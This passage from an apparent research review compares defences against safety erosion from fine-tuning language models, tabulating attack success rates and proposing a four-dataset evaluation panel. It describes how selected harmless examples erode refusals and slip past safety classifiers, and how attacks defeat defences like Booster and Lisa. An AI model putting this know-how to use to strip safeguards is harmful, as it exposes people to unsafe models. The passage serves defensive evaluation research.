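| Qi, Panda and colleagues | Llama 2 | SAMSum | None | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% | 92% |
| Qi, Panda and colleagues | Llama 2 | SQL Create Context | None | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% | 88% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Llama 2 | GSM8K | None | 0% | 18.1% | 1.1% | 94% |
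| Lyu and colleagues | Mistral | GSM8K | None | 4.5% | 48.0% | 19.0% | 67% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 2 | Dolly | None | – | 16.0% | 4.6% | at least 71% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 2 | Alpaca | None | – | 18.5% | 8.1% | at least 56% |
| *DataShield* | Llama 3.1 | Alpaca | None | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% | 58% |
| *DataShield* | Llama 3.1 | Dolly | None | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% | 48% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 | Code | None | – | 28.0% | 22.0% | at least 21% |
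| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 | Maths | None | – | 18.8% | 18.0% | at least 4% |
| *RefusalGuard* | Llama 3.1 | Ten harmful examples | All | – | 70.5% | 0.85% | at least 98% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 | GSM8K | – | – | – | 3.6% | – |

Kim and colleagues counted keywords, and *RefusalGuard* counted every answer that was not a refusal. Most of the other figures come from judge models. The studies also used different test requests, so the shares are a better guide than the ASRs, but neither is enough to rank the defences.

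Few of these baselines are as low as the hypothetical 3%. Qi, Panda and colleagues provide the clearest example of a mild one, which is not in the table. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on GSM8K, which raised its ASR by only 1.8 points, or about six requests in 330. If they had used no other dataset, even a perfect defence could have prevented only about six harmful answers.

The headline result for GuardSpace has a different problem, because it compares the defence with a rival, AsFT, but not with an undefended model. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the harmful score was 3.6% with GuardSpace and 14.4% with AsFT, and task accuracy was slightly higher with GuardSpace (28.0% against 26.0%). This is good evidence that GuardSpace beats AsFT on that dataset, but it doesn't show whether AsFT prevented most of the erosion or hardly any. Averaged over GSM8K and two classification datasets, SST-2 and AGNews,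 the harmful score was 2.40% with GuardSpace and 8.13% with AsFT. The two classification datasets alone therefore averaged about 1.8% with GuardSpace and 5.0% with AsFT, so most of the advantage comes from the maths data.

Without the defence, the fine-tuned model in *RefusalGuard* gave many harmful answers, so there was plenty of erosion to prevent. How much the defence prevented is less certain than the ASR implies. Only 0.85% of the defended model's answers to AdvBench were not refusals, yet the average harmfulness score was 1.85. If every refusal scored 1, the average could be no higher than 1.03, even if every other answer scored 5. The column that appears to give the share of answers with the worst score lists 21%, which fits the average much better. By that measure, the defence reduced fully harmful answers from 67% to 21% on AdvBench and from 65.5% to 33% on DirectHarm4. These reductions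 are still large, at about 69% and 50% of the erosion if the original model gave no fully harmful answers. The defence also lowered maths accuracy from 76% to 67%.

### Defences tested on several datasets

Constrained fine-tuning, the method of Qi, Panda and colleagues, has the best record across datasets. It prevented about nine tenths of the erosion from both SAMSum and SQL data, and kept the attack success rate low after fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples. Qi, Panda and colleagues did not test it on benign examples selected because they erode safety, but it has a fair chance of working on those too, since it withstands openly harmful data.

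A simpler version of the defence, with a weak, equal penalty on every token, did almost as well on harmless data but failed with the harmful examples. Anyone who compared the two versions only on harmless data might well have chosen the simpler one.

Lyu and colleagues' safety prompt also worked on more than one dataset. It protected Llama 2 about as well after training on OpenOrca as after training on GSM8K. It was less effective on Mistral, so a defence can work across datasets and still depend on the model.

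How well a data filter works depends on what the dataset contains. *DataShield*'s filter prevented about half of the erosion from both Alpaca and Dolly. But Li and colleagues' filter, which mostly recognised point-by-point answers, had almost no effect on erosion from maths data, where such answers were rare.

A defence can also prevent a larger share of the erosion on the more damaging dataset. In the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding refusals prevented 85% of the erosion from the identity-shifting conversations but 37% of that from Alpaca. The identity-shifting mixture had a far larger proportion of refusals, which probably explains much of the difference. Still, one cannot assume that a defence gets weaker as the data gets more damaging.

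### Defences against outlier examples

Guan and colleagues tested several defences on the outlier examples they had selected from harmless datasets. The simplest was to screen the data for harmful content. Three safety classifiers flagged between 91 and 95 of 100 openly harmful examples but none of the 100 selected ones, so screening would not have changed the training data or the erosion.

Adding safety examples worked better. As few as five lowered the harmfulness score, but the effect of adding more depended on what they contained. With examples from a collection of mostly explicit refusals, the score kept falling as the number rose from 5 to 40. Adding more examples from the safe portion of BeaverTails, a dataset of rated answers, sometimes raised the score slightly. Many of those answers are merely neutral, such as one that explains how Greenland got its name.

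The contents of the safety data mattered just as much for Lisa, a defence that alternates between training on the user's data and on safety data. With BeaverTails as the safety data, no division of steps between the two solved the problem. With a version of BeaverTails that contained refusals, the harmfulness score was between 1.01 and 1.52. Without a defence, the scores for the selected examples were 3.47 (Alpaca) and 3.71 (Dolly), and the original model's score was 1.18. Using these scores instead of ASRs in the formula gives a share of at least 85%, whichever of the two datasets the team used.

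This is much more encouraging than the study's summary, which reports that most existing defences fail. However, the lowest scores probably came from runs that spent 18 of every 20 steps on safety data. A model trained this way may stay safe because it has barely trained on the user's data, and the published scores don't include a measure of what it learned.

One test in the same study could not have shown whether a defence works. After fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples, the undefended model's harmfulness score was 1.13, slightly below the original 1.18. There was no erosion to prevent, and the denominator of the share would be negative. Any defence that left the model alone, including Lisa with the neutral safety data, would have looked perfect on those examples.

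Lisa also does badly on some ordinary datasets. Hossain and colleagues compared it with plain LoRA on seven datasets, using Llama 2 and a keyword ASR on AdvBench. With harmless data alone, LoRA's ASR was between about 12% and 25%, but Lisa's reached 39% on one dataset. The defence must have added at least 14 points to the ASR there, so its share was negative. When the researchers replaced 30% of Alpaca with harmful examples, Lisa did better, with an ASR of 18.6% compared with 38.5% for LoRA. Lisa's developers designed it for such mixtures. The neutral answers in its usual safety data may explain the poor results on harmless data, although nobody has repeated the comparison with refusals instead.

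### TamperBench and RSN-Tune

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 21 open models, nine ways of removing their safeguards and several more defences. For each pairing of model and fine-tuning method, they tried 40 training settings and reported the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer is.

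One of the defences, RSN-Tune, was developed specifically for benign fine-tuning. It identifies "safety neurons", parts of the network that consistently respond to harmful requests, sets aside any that also matter for general ability, and trains the rest on refusals. Hossain and colleagues found no evidence that their version of RSN-Tune reduced harm after benign fine-tuning. The original code gave no benefit in their tests either, so a programming error in their version is a less likely explanation.

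They publish no figures for this null result, so it is impossible to say how large a benefit they could have missed. The original evaluation may have been too mild, but a difference in models, training settings or test requests could equally explain the result. This failed replication is a reason not to rely on RSN-Tune until someone reports its effect with undefended baselines on several datasets.

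CRL, a defence that groups the model's representations of harmful prompts together, gave some protection when fine-tuning did moderate damage but none when the damage was severe. The only harmless dataset used to test it was 1,350 passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books. After fine-tuning on these passages, undefended Llama 3 had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for the CRL version. After deliberately harmful training, both averaged 0.85.

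The most direct comparison of mild and severe damage comes from tests of a defence called Booster. Researchers first tuned its settings against a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, which on its own would suggest that the problem was almost solved. Against the full attack, every version of the defence on every model scored at least 0.82, about the same as undefended models.

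A defence can also seem to protect a model because it has made the model less capable. A released version of Llama 3 with a defence called TAR had a worst-case harm score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most of it remained when a judge model graded the answers for content.

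### Have mild datasets led to overstated protection?

The arithmetic supports the claim that a test on mild data cannot establish protection on damaging data. It does not show that defence papers have overstated their protection by testing on mild data. Evidence for that stronger claim would be a defence that, with the same model and training recipe, prevents most of the erosion from a mild harmless dataset but little of the erosion from a damaging harmless one. None of the studies above contains such a case.

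The closest examples are the weak penalty, CRL and Booster, which each worked in an easier test and failed in a harder one, but the harder test always included harmful examples. Training on harmful answers may defeat a defence in ways that training on lists or sums does not. Comparisons between harmless datasets gave mixed results. Constrained fine-tuning and *DataShield*'s filter each prevented similar shares of the erosion on two datasets, while Li and colleagues' filter did worse on the less damaging dataset. With Kim and colleagues' settings, the identity-shifting data caused no measured erosion, although it had caused the most damage without them. The resulting model was a poor assistant, however.

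The criticism also does not apply to every paper. *RefusalGuard* used openly harmful examples for its main test, where its undefended baselines were between 67.5% and 75%. But results from such tests may not hold for harmless data. Lisa's results show that a defence that helps with harmful data can make matters worse when the data is harmless, and most customers have no harmful data.

It is fair to call the protection unproven for many combinations of defence and dataset. Nobody has yet published the evidence needed to call it overstated, although the experiment would take fairly few resources.

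### The case for mild datasets

Defence developers could reasonably reply that they want to protect ordinary customers, most of whom don't search their data for the most damaging examples. On this view, a full dataset of maths problems or news articles represents normal use, while a selected set of 100 examples is a rare worst case. Guan and colleagues partly agree. They call fine-tuning on only 100 selected examples unrealistic, because the resulting model would usually do its job badly and its owner would probably abandon it.

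Rare cases can still account for much of the harm. The hypothetical defence might serve 100 customers, 95 with the mild dataset and 5 with the damaging one. If each customer's model received 100 harmful requests without the defence, the mild group's models would give 285 harmful answers in total and the damaging group's would give 250. The five customers with the damaging dataset would account for nearly half the harmful answers. An evaluation that left them out would miss most of the harm a good defence could prevent.

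The damage can also persist through later training on ordinary data. Guan and colleagues trained Llama 2 on their selected examples and then on 2,000 clinical questions and answers. Its harmfulness score was between 2.78 and 3.39, depending on the learning rate, compared with 1.31 after training on the clinical data alone. With examples selected by two-sided gradient matching, the score was between 1.62 and 2.13, so how much damage remains depends on which examples caused it.

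It is also unclear how typical the mild datasets are. These studies mostly reused datasets from earlier papers and did not sample what customers upload. A company that wants a model to write database queries or short summaries has an ordinary purpose, and its data will have a very uniform format even if nobody selects for that. Alpaca is very ordinary instruction data, and fine-tuning on it produced an ASR of 75.4% in one Llama 3.1 experiment. The reply justifies including mild datasets in an evaluation, but is a poor argument for using only those.

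### A panel of four datasets

SafeTuneBed already provides much of what a better evaluation needs. It covers seven harmless datasets: two for classification (SST-2 and AGNews), GSM8K, dialogue summaries, database queries, Alpaca and Dolly. It can mix harmful examples into each, and Hossain and colleagues ran every defence with 0%, 5% and 30% harmful data. It lacks a set of harmless examples selected for the damage they do to safety. Adding one would make a panel of four possible. The baselines below come from studies that fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat without a defence.

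| Role in the panel | Possible dataset | Undefended ASR | Test and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | GSM8K, full training set | 3.3% | HEx-PHI, GPT-4 |
| Typical instructions | Alpaca | 16.1% | HEx-PHI, GPT-4 |
| Format-heavy | SAMSum | 23.4% | HEx-PHI, GPT-4 |
| Selected subset | 100 Alpaca examples chosen by two-sided gradient matching | 66.5% | AdvBench, GPT-3.5 |

Which datasets researchers choose matters less than how much each one measurably erodes safety without a defence. SAMSum hardly affected Gemma's safety, so it would not test a defence on that model, and researchers would need a different format-heavy dataset. They therefore need to fine-tune each new model without the defence as well, using the same training recipe, templates, requests and judge as in the defended runs. SafeTuneBed's default recipes are not suitable for comparing datasets, since they imply about 50,000 updates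 on GSM8K and fewer than 800 on Alpaca.

The selected subset needs the most care. Examples that gradient matching picked from Alpaca damaged Llama 3.1's safety less than random ones did, so a subset that works for one model may be useless for another. A filter should be tested on examples chosen by a different method, because it would remove the ones chosen by its own score. If a defence changes the model before fine-tuning, as Booster and CRL do, the examples that most damaged the original model may no longer be the worst ones, so a strict test would also select examples using the defended model.

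Researchers should report the share for each dataset separately, because an average would give equal weight to the mild set, where three answers can move the share by a third, and the selected set, where the estimate is far more stable. For the mild set, the number of harmful answers and the effect on task accuracy are more informative than the share, since a defence can do harm there even when it has little to prevent. Mixtures with harmful examples should have separate rows, because success with them does not carry over to harmless data.

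The panel would not need much compute. Hossain and colleagues used about 200 hours on a single GPU for all their training and evaluation. Testing four datasets with and without a defence makes eight configurations, or 40 training runs if each is repeated five times. A team that could test only two datasets would learn most from the typical instruction set and the selected subset.
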